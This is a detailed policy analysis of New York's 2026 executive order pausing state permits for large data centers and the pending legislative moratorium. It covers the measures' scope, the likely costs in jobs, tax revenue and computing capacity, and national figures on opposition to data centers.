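Governor Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on July 14, 2026, 40 days after the Legislature passed the Act. The order stops DEC from processing permit applications for many of the largest proposed data centers until another state agency finishes an environmental study. By December 2, Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the Act, which had not yet reached her.

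Hochul signed the executive order, not the Act, but some coverage confused the two. Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban* reported that she had "signed into law Senate Bill S10642," which is the Act.

### What the order pauses

The order applies to data centers that "consume or can consume" at least 50 MW, according to ISOC LIVE's summary, *New York State E.O. 62*. DEC must set aside any application for a discretionary permit to build or expand one, unless it found the application complete before July 14. An application is complete when DEC has enough information to start its formal review, so a developer with a complete application may still be far from getting a permit.

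As under the Act, a developer can't avoid the pause by splitting up a project, because facilities on the same site or on adjoining sites count together. DEC can also require applicants to state in writing whether their project involves a data center. That makes it harder to get, for example, a wetlands permit without revealing what the land is for.

The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. The Act exempts only research facilities that a public research institution owns or controls. The order gives quantum computing and biomedical research as examples, but its list isn't exhaustive, so a company that develops AI models might argue that its data center is used mainly for research.

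Local governments can still approve or reject projects. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that a data center of any size could go ahead if it needs only local approvals. Few data centers above 50 MW are likely to need only local approvals, since their backup generators alone may require a state air permit.

### How long the pause could last

The pause in Hochul's order has no end date. It continues until the Department of Public Service (DPS) submits a final generic environmental impact statement, a study of the effects of data centers as a class. Hochul's office, however, announced a pause of "up to one year," and Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers*, a law firm's note to clients, describes it the same way. Two other law firms, Davis Wright Tremaine and Foley & Lardner, found no deadline for the study, although the order sets deadlines for several other tasks.

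One year is therefore the governor's estimate of how long the pause will last. If DPS finished in nine months, DEC could resume processing applications in April 2027. If it took 18 months, Hochul would have to let the pause run past the announced year or change the order before the study was done. She can amend or revoke an executive order at any time.

The order avoids a weakness in the Act by tying the pause to the study. Under the Act, permits could resume six months before the state's report was due. In *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, Assemblymember Anna Kelles, who sponsored the original three-year moratorium bill, welcomed this part of the order but noted that the Act requires a broader study. Both studies would cover energy, water, air quality, noise and disadvantaged communities, but the Act's would also cover electronic waste, farmland and public health.

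### Four invented projects

The table compares the two measures using four invented projects. Each needs a discretionary DEC permit that it doesn't yet have, and none has started construction.

| Project on July 14, 2026 | Under the Act, if signed | Under the executive order |
|---|---|---|
| 15 MW | Not paused | Not paused |
| 30 MW, no permit | Paused | Not paused |
| 80 MW, incomplete application | Paused | Paused |
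| 80 MW, complete application | Paused | Not paused |

The 30 MW project shows the effect of the different size thresholds. The 80 MW project with a complete application shows that the order also protects developers who had finished their paperwork. DEC has been free to approve that project since July, and the Act would not cancel permits already issued, so it can stop fewer such projects the longer it remains unsigned.

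The order is narrower than the Act overall, as DLA Piper says, but it is stricter in some ways. Suppose an 80 MW project had poured its foundations, but its application for a required air permit was still incomplete. The Act would exempt the project because construction had begun, while the order puts the application on hold.

The order also makes DEC set applications aside during the pause, whereas the Act would let it keep reviewing them. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* adds that this temporarily bars environmental reviews of individual projects. A developer could therefore wait much longer than the pause, because most of the review would come afterward.

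Both pauses would apply if Hochul signed the Act. If she signed it in mid-December 2026, an 80 MW project without a permit would have to wait until at least mid-December 2027, even if DPS finished its study in the summer of 2027.

### The order's other instructions

Most of the order's other provisions tell agencies to study something or give advice. ISOC LIVE lists these deadlines:

| Task | Agency | Deadline |
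|---|---|---|
| Publish advice for towns negotiating with developers | Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency | 60 days (September 12) |
| Form a working group on grid connections | DPS | 60 days (September 12) |
| Report on how utilities study the effects of large customers | DPS | 90 days (October 12) |
| Report on data centers' water withdrawals | DEC | 12 months (July 14, 2027) |

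DPS must also consider a Grid Acceleration Fund to protect other customers from the cost of serving data centers. The fund could require data centers to pay for grid improvements in advance, cut their electricity use when the grid is strained, and contribute to an insurance pool in case a developer abandons a project. The Act would go further by requiring separate rates that charge data centers the full cost of serving them.

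The pause prevents new costs from the projects it delays, but only while it delays them. After that, who pays for new transmission and other infrastructure depends on whether the state creates the fund or adopts new rates. Hochul's press release, reproduced in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, therefore overstates the pause's effect when it says the pause "will ensure" that New Yorkers don't pay for this infrastructure.

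The New York Public Service Commission (2026) opened the case that includes the impact statement in February, five months before the order. The case is about connecting large customers. The commission wanted to protect other customers from extra costs, but it also wanted "timely, predictable, and cost-effective interconnection" so that New York could compete for industry. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, DPS is due to hold a technical conference in that case by December 31, 2026, and to publish a white paper with a full proposal by February 12, 2027.

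Hochul also said she would ask the Legislature to repeal sales tax exemptions for very large data centers. The repeal would require a new law, and the next session runs from January to June 2027. Legislators may have to vote on the repeal before DPS finishes the impact statement.

### Why she didn't sign the bill instead

Hochul was slow to support a statewide pause, and in May she still called data centers a local decision. On July 10, supporters of the bill compared her unfavorably with New Jersey's governor, who had just signed three laws on electricity costs. "Platitudes about protecting ratepayers and fighting climate change aren't enough," Liz Moran of Earthjustice said in the press release *Governor Hochul* (readMedia, 2026). Hochul issued the order four days later.

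The governor's staff said an executive order was the fastest way to act while she continued to negotiate with the Legislature, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026). One staff member also called the legislation complicated, Foley & Lardner reports. The argument about speed is only partly convincing, because the Act would take effect as soon as she signed it. The order was faster only if she wanted to change the bill first.

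Hochul probably preferred the order to the Act because it let her pause the largest projects without accepting the Act's permanent rules on electricity rates, renewable energy and construction labor. *Kathy Hochul's business-friendly data center plan* (Curi, 2026) describes her as trying to find Democrats a position on data centers that isn't explicitly anti-business. Foley & Lardner says lawyers have compared the order to her handling of New York City's congestion pricing in 2024, when she used executive action to adjust a policy the Legislature had passed.

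Some critics thought Hochul's motive was political. Assemblymember Bill Conrad told BTPM (2026), a public broadcaster in western New York, that she was acting "to appease people on this issue," and asked, "Why wouldn't she just sign our bill?" The order came less than four months before an election, and more New Yorkers liked the idea of a moratorium than disliked it. But neither fact rules out her stated reasons. When she signed the order, she said that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*).

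### How activists, business groups and Trump responded

Supporters of the Act mostly welcomed the order but still wanted the bill to become law. In *Governor Hochul Signs First In Nation Pause on Data Center Permits*, Alliance for Green Economy called the order a meaningful step that would protect "some communities" and asked Hochul to sign the bill to protect others. Earthjustice said the order would work best in combination with the Act. Kelles called signing the Act "the next important step." Assemblymember Didi Barrett, the Act's Assembly sponsor, thanked Hochul for recognizing the urgency and hoped that talks on the bill would continue.

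Contractors and technology companies objected. According to WSHU's *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium* (2026), Marc Herbst of the Long Island Contractors' Association said the pause meant "real work disappears for our members," who build the roads and power lines that data centers need. His group hoped the pause would be short. Amy Bos of NetChoice, which represents technology companies, argued that other states had protected ratepayers without halting investment. She also cited the pledge companies had signed at the White House to pay for their own power.

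President Trump attacked the order the day after Hochul signed it, calling it "a terrible decision" made "for political reasons" and saying she had "terminated all Data Centers being built, or to be built" in New York (Reisman, 2026, *Trump knocks Hochul's data center moratorium*). That description is wrong because the order is temporary, doesn't apply to data centers below 50 MW, and lets developers who already have permits keep building. Trump also wrote that the taxes and jobs from data centers were "LIQUID GOLD" that would now go to other states.

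Hochul replied that she disagreed with handing over taxpayers' money without conditions. She predicted that developers would return "on our terms" once New York had clear rules, according to WSHU. She argues that companies will accept stricter rules in exchange for certainty. But the order also created uncertainty, because developers don't know when the pause will end or whether the Act's rules will also apply to them.

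### What the state has done since July

Empire State Development published an outline of its advice to towns along with the order and took comments until August 13, according to Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline*. The finished Community Investment Framework came out on September 15, three days late. It recommends that local governments seek at least $1 million in community investment per megawatt a developer proposes, Ward (2026) reports in *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers*.

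At $1 million per megawatt, the total for the 300 MW project in Lysander would be at least $300 million, or about $13,000 for each of the town's 23,000 residents. This would add only about 3 percent to the developer's costs, based on the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's estimate that a 1 GW data center costs $30 billion to build.

Morales (2026), in *New York State recommends demanding AI data centers pay $1 million*, reports that the framework could bring New York towns more than $9 billion. At the minimum rate, developers would have to build more than 9,000 MW to pay that much, nearly all the capacity Senator Gonzalez counted in the state's queue in June. Developers will probably abandon many of those projects. Morales also reports that the framework advises towns to plan for maintenance costs and for companies abandoning their sites.

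Beam (2026), in *Gov. Hochul introduces 'Community Investment Framework' for AI data centers*, describes the framework as a set of suggestions, so a developer can refuse to pay or look for a town that asks for less. The Act would make payments to host communities mandatory but doesn't say how large they should be. If Hochul signed it, the PSC could use the $1 million figure as a starting point.

On September 21, Hochul announced requirements on transparency, safety and incident reporting. *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026) describes them as rules for data center developers and operators. They may instead have been mainly about the RAISE Act, a New York law on the safety practices of companies that develop AI. If so, they probably had little effect on how companies build or power data centers.

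Hochul promoted the pause again on October 6 at a farm in Dutchess County, alongside U.S. Representatives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Pat Ryan. State officials were still working on rules to protect electricity customers, water supplies and host communities, according to *Hochul highlights data center permit pause, plans to protect utility customers* (2026). DPS does not appear to have published a draft of the impact statement by early December. It would still have to take public comments, hold a hearing and write the final version, so it would have little time to finish by mid-July 2027.

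### Is the order open to a legal challenge?

No developer appears to have sued over the order by early December, although Davis Wright Tremaine lists several grounds for a challenge. A court might find that the governor can't suspend permit processing on her own, or that the order amounts to a new regulation and the state should have followed its formal rulemaking procedure. A developer who has already spent heavily on construction might claim a vested right to finish.

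The Act would remove some of this legal risk, since the Legislature clearly has the power to tell DEC when to issue permits. A developer could still claim a vested right, but the Act exempts projects that have started construction, which are the most likely to have such a claim.

A lawsuit may also not be worth the trouble, because it could take as long as the pause and the developer would still need permits from the agency it had sued.

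### Which projects are on hold?

DEC does not appear to have published a list of the applications it has set aside. The headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the halted projects at $10 billion. At $30 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for only about 330 MW, or roughly one project the size of Lysander's, so the figure probably covers only some of the projects or leaves out the cost of the servers.

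Most of New York's best-known data center disputes are over projects large enough for the order to cover, including those in Massena, Lysander, Tonawanda, Ilion, Albany and Lansing, and at the STAMP site in Genesee County.

Each of these projects is on hold if it needs a discretionary DEC permit and DEC had not found its application complete by July 14. The Albany project is very likely on hold, since its developer had barely begun. The Massena project may need a state air permit for its diesel generators. The order may add little delay in Tonawanda, where a backlog at the grid operator had already stalled the project.

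The Lansing project may be an exception, as its developer, TeraWulf, expects, if DEC had already found its applications complete or if it needs no new discretionary permit because it reuses a former power plant. If the project has a complete application but no permit, the Act could still stop it, which gives Lansing's residents a particular reason to want Hochul to sign the Act. If the project needs nothing from DEC, neither measure would stop it.

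The Act would cover the data centers proposed in Orangeburg, but most or all of them are too small for the order unless the state counts adjoining ones together. Foley & Lardner warns developers of projects just under 50 MW that Hochul and the Legislature could still agree on a lower threshold.

### The bill's slow path to the governor

The Act was one of more than 750 bills the Legislature passed in its 2026 session, and it was still awaiting action in early September (Hughes, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*, 2026). Hochul said there was a long process for deciding which bills to take up first. In late August, Gonzalez publicly urged her to sign the Act (*Gonzalez urges Hochul to sign broader data center bill*, 2026).

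Environmental groups had another reason to press for a signature, as the state had weakened its climate law in the budget earlier that year. Bloomberg Government's *New York Green Advocates Reckon With Climate Loss to Hochul* reports that Kelles, who voted against those changes, hoped the data center bill would make up for some of the harm. A spokesperson for Hochul said at the time only that the governor was reviewing the bill.

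On December 2, Gonzalez spoke at a rally for the bill. Dalban reported that lawmakers thought the existing moratorium didn't go far enough.

Once the Legislature delivers the bill, Hochul has ten days to sign it, veto it, or sign it on the condition that legislators agree to amend it, according to Greenberg Traurig. Governors typically have until the end of the year to act on bills, according to Bloomberg Government, but if this one arrived in the last days of December, her decision could come in early January.

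Governor Hochul seems most likely to sign the bill conditionally. She would sign it as it stands, and legislators would pass a second law, called a chapter amendment, with the changes they and the governor had agreed on. Conrad expected Hochul to seek amendments, and said in July that bills like this usually aren't signed until December.

The amendments can be extensive. In December 2025, Hochul agreed to sign the RAISE Act only after legislators accepted changes that essentially rewrote it, using a California law as the base, according to City & State (2025). She could also ask for changes to this bill, such as raising the threshold to 50 MW to match her order or loosening the renewable energy targets. Unless the second law passed at the same time, the Act's pause would take effect the day she signed, with a 20 MW threshold until legislators changed it.

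If Hochul vetoed the bill, her executive order would remain in force, but the permanent rules would need a new bill in 2027. The Legislature could override a veto with two-thirds of the members of each house, which is 100 votes in the Assembly and 42 in the Senate, and the bill passed with 102 and 44. But New York's legislators rarely override a governor, and they would have to return to Albany to do so before the newly elected Legislature takes over in January.

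## What would a pause cost in jobs, tax revenue and computing capacity?

Opponents of New York's pause argue that companies will build data centers whatever one state does, so New York only loses the benefits. "The question is will the jobs be here?" Assemblymember Josh Jensen, a Rochester-area Republican, said during the June debate, according to Newsday. Building unions warned that the moratorium would send data centers elsewhere long after it ended. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, called twelve months "far too long" and predicted that companies would invest elsewhere, King reports.

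Some host communities also object that the state is overruling them. Mark Masse runs the Genesee County Economic Development Center, the agency behind the 500 MW project at the STAMP industrial site. In *State Legislature expected to pass moratorium on new data centers* (Rivers, 2026), he said the developer, Stream, might have broken ground within weeks, and he called the Act an "egregious infringement on our local decision-making rights."

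New York would lose far fewer jobs and much less tax revenue from a pause if developers wait than if they leave. A developer who waits a year still hires the workers and pays the taxes, only later.

### Construction and permanent jobs

Most of the jobs are in construction. Goldman Sachs economists estimate that employment in the kinds of construction that data centers use has risen 319,000 above the broader construction trend since 2022, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In June their estimate was 212,000. Both figures are estimates relative to that trend, not counts of data center workers. The work on each data center ends when the building is done, but a steady supply of projects can keep an electrician employed for years, which helps explain why the unions object even to a short gap.

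The table gives promoters' figures for four projects, taken from Rivers, Truthout's *A Data Center Is Getting a $77 Million Tax Break*, the Illinois television station WAND, and Parlato's *Niagara Falls Project Answers the Concerns Behind New York's Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

| Project | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Stream, Genesee County, New York | 1,200 over five years | 125 |
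| JPMorgan Chase expansion, Rockland County, New York | More than 1,400 | 1 |
| CyrusOne, Sangamon County, Illinois | At least 500, over four to six years | – |
| Niagara Digital Campus, Niagara Falls, New York | – | 550 |

In *A $19.4 Billion Opportunity for Genesee County and Greater Rochester, NY*, the business group Greater Rochester Enterprise promises more than 6,000 construction jobs at the Stream site, five times as many as Rivers reports. Both figures may describe the same work, since 1,200 people working for five years would put in 6,000 years of labor.

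The Niagara Falls figure is harder to believe. That project would cost $1.5 billion, compared with $19.4 billion for Stream's, and its promoters expect more than 50 times as many permanent jobs per dollar. They may be counting jobs outside the data center.

### What the jobs cost in tax breaks

According to a study by the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, New York agencies have committed at least $321 million since 2013 to 11 data centers in Rockland County, which produced 298 full-time-equivalent jobs. That is $1.08 million per job (Khalifeh, 2026, *NY subsidies for Rockland County data centers top $320M, report says*). The companies have not yet claimed all of the money.

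Part of the total is cheap electricity from the New York Power Authority. Reinvent Albany says the data centers paid $12.88 per megawatt-hour, while an average household paid $244, about 19 times as much. But the household price probably includes delivery, and Reinvent Albany's *Support for Gov. Hochul’s Commitment to Pass Law* (2026) says households pay six times as much. The authority replies that the public doesn't subsidize this power and that data centers use only about 2 percent of what the program can supply.

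The cost per job is higher for the newest projects. Stream wants about $1.46 billion in sales and mortgage tax exemptions, or $11.7 million per permanent job. Partnership for the Public Good's *We know a lot about bad tax breaks in Western New York* uses this figure to argue against the deal. The JPMorgan Chase expansion would get about $77 million for its one job. Steven Porath, director of the Rockland agency that approved the exemption, told Truthout that cost per job is an "outdated" measure. His analysis found more than $100 million in local economic benefits.

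Porath is right that the measure leaves out construction. If Stream's 125 employees worked for 30 years, they would add 3,750 years of labor to the builders' 6,000. The exemptions would then cost about $150,000 for each year of one person's work, which is still a lot of public money.

Those figures come from critics and promoters. Georgia's state auditors published an estimate based on a university study. The researchers estimated how much data center activity the state's sales tax exemption had caused and credited the exemption with 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 operating jobs, according to the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Data Center Tax Exemption Summary* (2025). The auditors concluded that the resulting growth, about $1.25 billion, was significantly larger than the revenue the state gave up. But most of that growth went to workers and companies, and the state treasury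 got back only $41.5 million in fiscal year 2025.

### Local taxes in Loudoun County

Supporters of data centers often cite Loudoun County, Virginia. The county estimates that its data centers pay about $26 in taxes for every $1 of county services they use, according to Olney Enterprise's *How Much Revenue Do Data Centers Generate For Local Governments?*. AI Buildout Tracker, a website that doesn't name its author, says the data centers supply 38 percent of the county's general fund from 3 percent of its land. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026) reports that some Northern Virginia counties have used this income to lower residents' property tax rates, and that the mayor of Covington, Georgia, has said an Amazon complex might let the city stop taxing owner-occupied homes.

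Few places can copy Loudoun, whose revenue depends on taxing the computers in data centers. Those computers can be worth far more than the building, and companies replace them every few years. New York exempts movable property such as servers from property tax, so a town there can tax little more than the land and buildings, and its development agency may reduce even that tax.

A county can also gain tax revenue while its state loses it. Virginia's tax exemption for data centers costs the state roughly $1.6 billion a year. At least ten states lose more than $100 million a year this way, according to Good Jobs First (2025), a group that tracks business subsidies.

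### The Genesee County project

Before the June vote, opponents of the moratorium said the Stream project could bring Genesee County nearly $500 million in local revenue over 30 years, according to *Data center moratorium nears vote* (2026). In the same week, Masse's agency estimated about $700 million. The table shows that the estimates have grown along with the project. Its 2025 figures come from Video News Service's *GENESEE COUNTY/GCEDC Board approves $6.3 billion Data Center in Alabama* (2025), and its February figures from Rivers's *Stream Data Center at STAMP offers ‘generational revenue’ for Genesee County* (2026).

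| Date | Investment | Local revenue | Tax breaks sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $6.3 billion | $218 million over 20 years | $472 million |
| February 2026 | Over $11 billion | $285 million over 30 years | $744 million |
| June 2026 | $19.4 billion | $700 million over 30 years | $1.46 billion |

Some of the larger totals may include sales tax on the data center's electricity. In February, officials expected that tax to raise $18 million a year for the county and the state. If the county and state split it evenly, the county would receive $270 million over 30 years.

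A one-year pause would cost the county the full $500 million or $700 million only if Stream left for good and nobody else used the site. If Stream waited, the county would get its first payment a year late. Payments totaling $700 million over 30 years would average about $23 million a year.

The promised revenue is also roughly equal to the local half of the sales tax exemption, $716 million. Most of the exemption would come in the first few years, as Stream bought its equipment, while the revenue would arrive over decades. Other public bodies would also lose money. The regional transit authority would give up $6.2 million, according to Barnhart's *Let's Talk About STAMP*.

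Masse's agency can reply that there would be no sales tax to collect if the data center weren't built. That argument holds if Stream would build only with the exemption, because the county then gives up nothing it would otherwise have had. But if Stream would build anyway, the exemption cancels out the project's main benefit to the county. The exemptions equal about 7.5 percent of the planned investment, which is enough to matter to a developer but perhaps not enough to decide where it builds.

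### Ending the exemption

Governor Hochul wants the Legislature to end sales tax breaks for data centers in its 2027 session. Reinvent Albany welcomed the plan but prefers a bill by Senator Rachel May and Assemblymember Anna Kelles that would also end property tax breaks and cheap hydropower for data centers.

Evidence from Georgia suggests that many data centers would still come without tax exemptions. Cheap electricity attracted developers there far more than the exemptions did, according to WABE's *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*. But New York has the second-highest commercial electricity rates in North America, according to a ranking cited by Bisnow, so developers may be less willing to pay sales tax there as well.

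Repealing the sales tax exemption could drive away more projects than the pause does, because it would permanently raise developers' costs. But it would also bring in revenue from every developer that stayed. If Stream built its whole project without the exemption, the state and local governments would share about $1.43 billion.

Other states are becoming less generous too. Arizona has put a three-year pause on new sales tax breaks for data centers (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order*, 2026). Maryland Governor Wes Moore plans to seek repeal of his state's exemption (Ramirez, *Maryland governor signs executive order establishing new framework for data center development*, 2026). If enough states do the same, developers will have less to gain by leaving New York over taxes.

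### Computing capacity

AI companies need data centers to train new models and run them for customers. If they can't get enough computing power, they may have to raise prices, limit use or delay research. Some people also worry that a delay in the United States could let Chinese companies catch up. The law firm Cuddy & Feder points out that data centers also handle online payments and other ordinary services, and that the Act's pause would apply to mid-sized data centers as well as the giant ones built for AI.

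Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts that U.S. data centers will need 66 GW in 2027, up from 31 GW in 2025, an average increase of 17.5 GW a year.

New York's share of that increase is small. In 2025 the state's grid operator expected at most 4 GW of large projects to be running by 2035, or about 0.4 GW a year, a little over 2 percent of the national increase. The state's queue has since doubled, but even twice as much construction would keep New York's share below 5 percent. A one-year pause in New York alone would hardly affect the national supply of computing power. A national moratorium could hold back many gigawatts, depending on whether it exempted projects already under construction.

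The argument about capacity also conflicts with the argument about jobs. If developers can easily build in another state, New York loses jobs but the country loses little computing power. If they can't, because sites with enough electricity are scarce, the country has to wait for the computing power, but developers have a strong reason to return to New York when the pause ends.

### Would the projects go elsewhere?

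As of early December, no developer appears to have publicly moved a New York project to another state because of the pause. The unions and legislators who predicted such moves in June did not name a developer in Newsday's account. It may be too early to tell, since developers often study several sites at once and can drop one without announcing it.

There is better evidence that developers move short distances. After Tucson's council rejected Project Blue, the developer got approval from the surrounding county. Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026) reports that some residents of Lansing, Michigan, feared a moratorium would push developers to other cities. But Deep Green had already withdrawn its proposal there in April, three months before the moratorium passed, so the moratorium didn't drive it away.

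Other states are still recruiting data centers. In September, Tuscaloosa County, Alabama, announced a $3.2 billion data center whose developer will pay $270 million in community benefits over 20 years (Everett, 2026, *Tuscaloosa County lands $3.2 billion data center*). Georgia's main utility has approval to add nearly 10 GW of generating capacity, 80 percent of it for data centers, WABE reports.

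If a project moves to another state, its pollution could increase. The change depends more on which power plants run more to supply the data center than on the average power mix. Bisnow's *Data Center Moratorium On Gov. Hochul's Desk* cites an estimate that at least 70 percent of New York's electricity will come from renewable sources. A coal plant emits about 1 metric ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a gas plant about 0.4. If a 500 MW data center ran constantly on extra coal power in another state instead of extra gas power in New York, it would add about 2.6 million tons a year. If gas plants supplied it in both places, emissions would change little.

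Activists want many states to act together so that developers have fewer places to go, and the Stop Data Centers Coalition wants Congress to halt construction nationwide. Other legislatures have considered pauses, and Maine's passed one, but the governor vetoed it. For now, a developer who wants to avoid New York's pause has plenty of other places to build, though local opposition is making many of them less certain.

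### What a year costs, and what the state can learn

A year's delay costs a developer little if the company has only an option to buy land and is still waiting for a grid connection. It costs much more once the developer has borrowed money, ordered equipment or promised a customer an opening date. A delayed developer can also lose its place in line, as RCM Hill feared in Texas.

Landowners can bear some of the cost. The day before Hochul signed her order, the hydrogen company Plug Power announced that it would sell land at a western New York industrial park to Stream for $142 million. The companies moved the closing deadline to March 31, 2027 because of regulatory issues, according to WSHU's *Plug Power sells land to Stream Data Centers* (2026). If Plug could have used the money to pay off debt at 8 percent interest, a year's delay would cost it about $11 million. The new deadline is more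 than three months before the governor's pause is supposed to end, so the companies may have to move it again.

In a year, the state can measure noise at existing data centers, count the subsidies they receive and find out how much water they need on the hottest days. It can also decide how to charge them for electricity. Companies and advocates who commented to the PSC already widely support making data centers cover the costs they impose, and using deposits or signed agreements to tell serious projects from speculative ones (Hirschfeld, 2026, *New York State Legislature Passes Bill to Examine Data Center Impacts*). A year is too short to learn how a new data center affects house prices or health.

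The state could do most of this research without a pause. A pause mainly keeps developers from getting permits under the old rules while officials write new ones. A data center may operate for decades, so a mistake in its permit could last much longer than the pause.

For a host community, the decision depends on how likely the developer is to leave. If a pause makes Stream 10 percentage points more likely to abandon Genesee County, the expected loss is $70 million, based on the agency's estimate of $700 million. But the pause might also let the county negotiate the state's recommended $1 million per megawatt, which would add $500 million to the promised revenue if Stream stays. A one-in-six chance of winning that amount would offset the expected loss. If the pause makes Stream 50 points more likely to leave, even certain success in the negotiations wouldn't be enough.

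### Approving projects one at a time

Bruce Blakeman, the Republican who ran against Hochul, wanted to let each community decide whether to accept a data center. Tech:NYC wants companies to work with communities and state agencies on plans to keep power affordable. Case-by-case approval under strict conditions would let a well-designed project go ahead without waiting for the state to study poorly designed ones.

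Maryland and Massachusetts are trying versions of this. Maryland's governor set rules on transparency and accountability but did not impose a pause or ban (Willis and Wintrode, *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan*, 2026). In Massachusetts, a developer must now get local approval before applying for state permits (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Healey order subjects proposed data centers to local approvals*, 2026). The Massachusetts rule lets a town refuse a data center without preventing other towns from accepting one.

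But a review of one project can miss the combined effect of many. The 28 large data centers in New York's queue could together require new power plants, even if each might look manageable alone. Towns may also compete for the same developer by asking for less, and a part-time board is unlikely to be able to check a large company's claims about noise or water.

The officials in charge may also have a stake in the outcome. Masse's agency leads the environmental review of the Stream project and would collect a fee if it went ahead. Arthur Barnes, who lives in nearby Shelby, told Rivers that the arrangement was "like the fox guarding the hen house." In February the fee was 0.75 percent of the development cost, or about $83 million. At the project's current size, it would be about $145 million. The agency says it would spend the money on public water and other business parks.

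Case-by-case approval would work better if the state set minimum conditions, an independent agency did the review, and developers agreed to follow any stricter rules adopted later. New York had few such conditions when Hochul ordered the pause in July. As the state finishes its rules, it has less reason to delay a developer willing to meet them.

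## Is the movement winning, and was New York a turning point?

Opponents are stopping more data centers than they did in 2024, and hundreds of local governments have adopted moratoriums or bans. But companies are building data centers at a record pace. New York's vote on June 4 was probably more a sign of the movement's growth than a cause of it, since local restrictions were already spreading quickly.

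"Winning" could mean that developers cancel projects, build them later, or build them on better terms. It could also mean that governments pass new laws, or that the country ends up with fewer data centers. Opponents can succeed by one measure and fail by another. For example, if a developer moves a project from one town to the next county, the town has won but the country has just as many data centers.

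### Projects blocked and delayed

Most estimates of the movement's success come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, which advises clients on political risks to large data center projects. Data Center Watch priced one of its 2025 reports at $2,500. It takes no side on whether the opponents are right, but it has a commercial reason to present opposition as important.

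Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* draws on searches of local news, government filings, petitions and social media. It counts a project as blocked if local authorities refuse to permit it or the developer withdraws it because of opposition, and as delayed if its schedule has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval.

The table also draws on Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, Fortune (2026) for the 2025 total, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) for the newest figures. The periods overlap, so the rows can't be added together to get a total.

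| Period | Projects | Value blocked or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| About two years to March 2025 | – | $64 billion |
| April–June 2025 | – | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

Only $18 billion of the original $64 billion was for blocked projects, and $14 billion of that was for one project in Arizona. The developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 after residents objected to the rezoning. Three months later, Tract announced a similar project nearby, with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats the two as separate projects, so the first still counts as blocked.

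The other $46 billion was for delayed projects, some of which had already been approved. Powhatan County, Virginia, approved a $3 billion data center in October 2024, but the project stayed on the list because it still needed a substation and power lines that opponents might fight. Delayed projects can also be defeated later. The Digital Gateway, beside the Manassas battlefield in Virginia, accounted for $24.7 billion of the delayed total, and county supervisors have since given up defending its rezoning.

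Cancellations are a clearer measure of success. Fortune reports six in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first three months of 2026. Opponents have therefore stopped far more projects than they used to, though developers have also proposed more. Some projects go ahead despite strong opposition. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data center began weeks after a local vote against it.

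The dollar totals are less steady because a few huge projects can dominate them. One quarter of 2025 accounted for almost two-thirds of that year's total, and the quarterly total fell by nearly half between the first and second quarters of 2026. A single decline doesn't show that opponents are losing, but it is inconsistent with the claim that their success keeps growing.

The number of opposition groups has leveled off too. Data Center Watch counted 396 at the end of 2025 and 833 by March 2026, according to Fortune (2026), but only 843 in the following quarter. Its first report found 142 but covered only 28 states, so some of the later growth probably came from a wider search.

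### Was opposition the reason?

Data Center Watch itself warns that blaming delays on opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape." A developer may also lack power, money or a customer. In Tonawanda, the project that residents were fighting was on hold because of the grid operator's backlog.

Many projects would be late even without protests. In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate expected delays at 30 to 50 percent of 140 data centers due to open that year, which had a total demand of 16 GW (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reports that up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction, although a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Sightline named opposition among the causes, along with shortages of power and grid equipment. *Reports* (Vincent, 2026), a summary of industry research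 from August, adds a shortage of workers.

TechSpot reports that the 45 projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter were more than half of the large developments Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. A group that looks for opposition will find contested projects more easily than quiet ones, so the figure doesn't show that opponents disrupted half of all new American projects. To estimate the effect of opposition, researchers would have to compare contested projects with similar uncontested ones, and no one appears to have done so.

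### How many places have a moratorium?

No official body keeps a national list of local moratoriums, and private counts vary widely. The table uses figures from Tom's Hardware, CRE Daily's *Fourteen States Debate Data Center Bans Amid Local Pushback*, The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom*, S&P Global, Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026), Adhikari's *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (2026), and ABC 10 News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026).

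| Date in 2026 | Count | What it includes | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 54 | 50 temporary bans, 4 permanent | U.S. Data Center Moratorium Tracker |
| Mid-June | Over 100 | Enacted or considered | CRE Daily |
| June | Over 300 | Bans and moratoriums | The Information |
| July 29 | 54 | Moratoriums | Bipartisan Policy Center |
| August | At least 76 | Attempts, most of them successful | National League of Cities |
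| September 10 | 632 | Pauses found in meeting records | GatherGov, a company that tracks local meetings |
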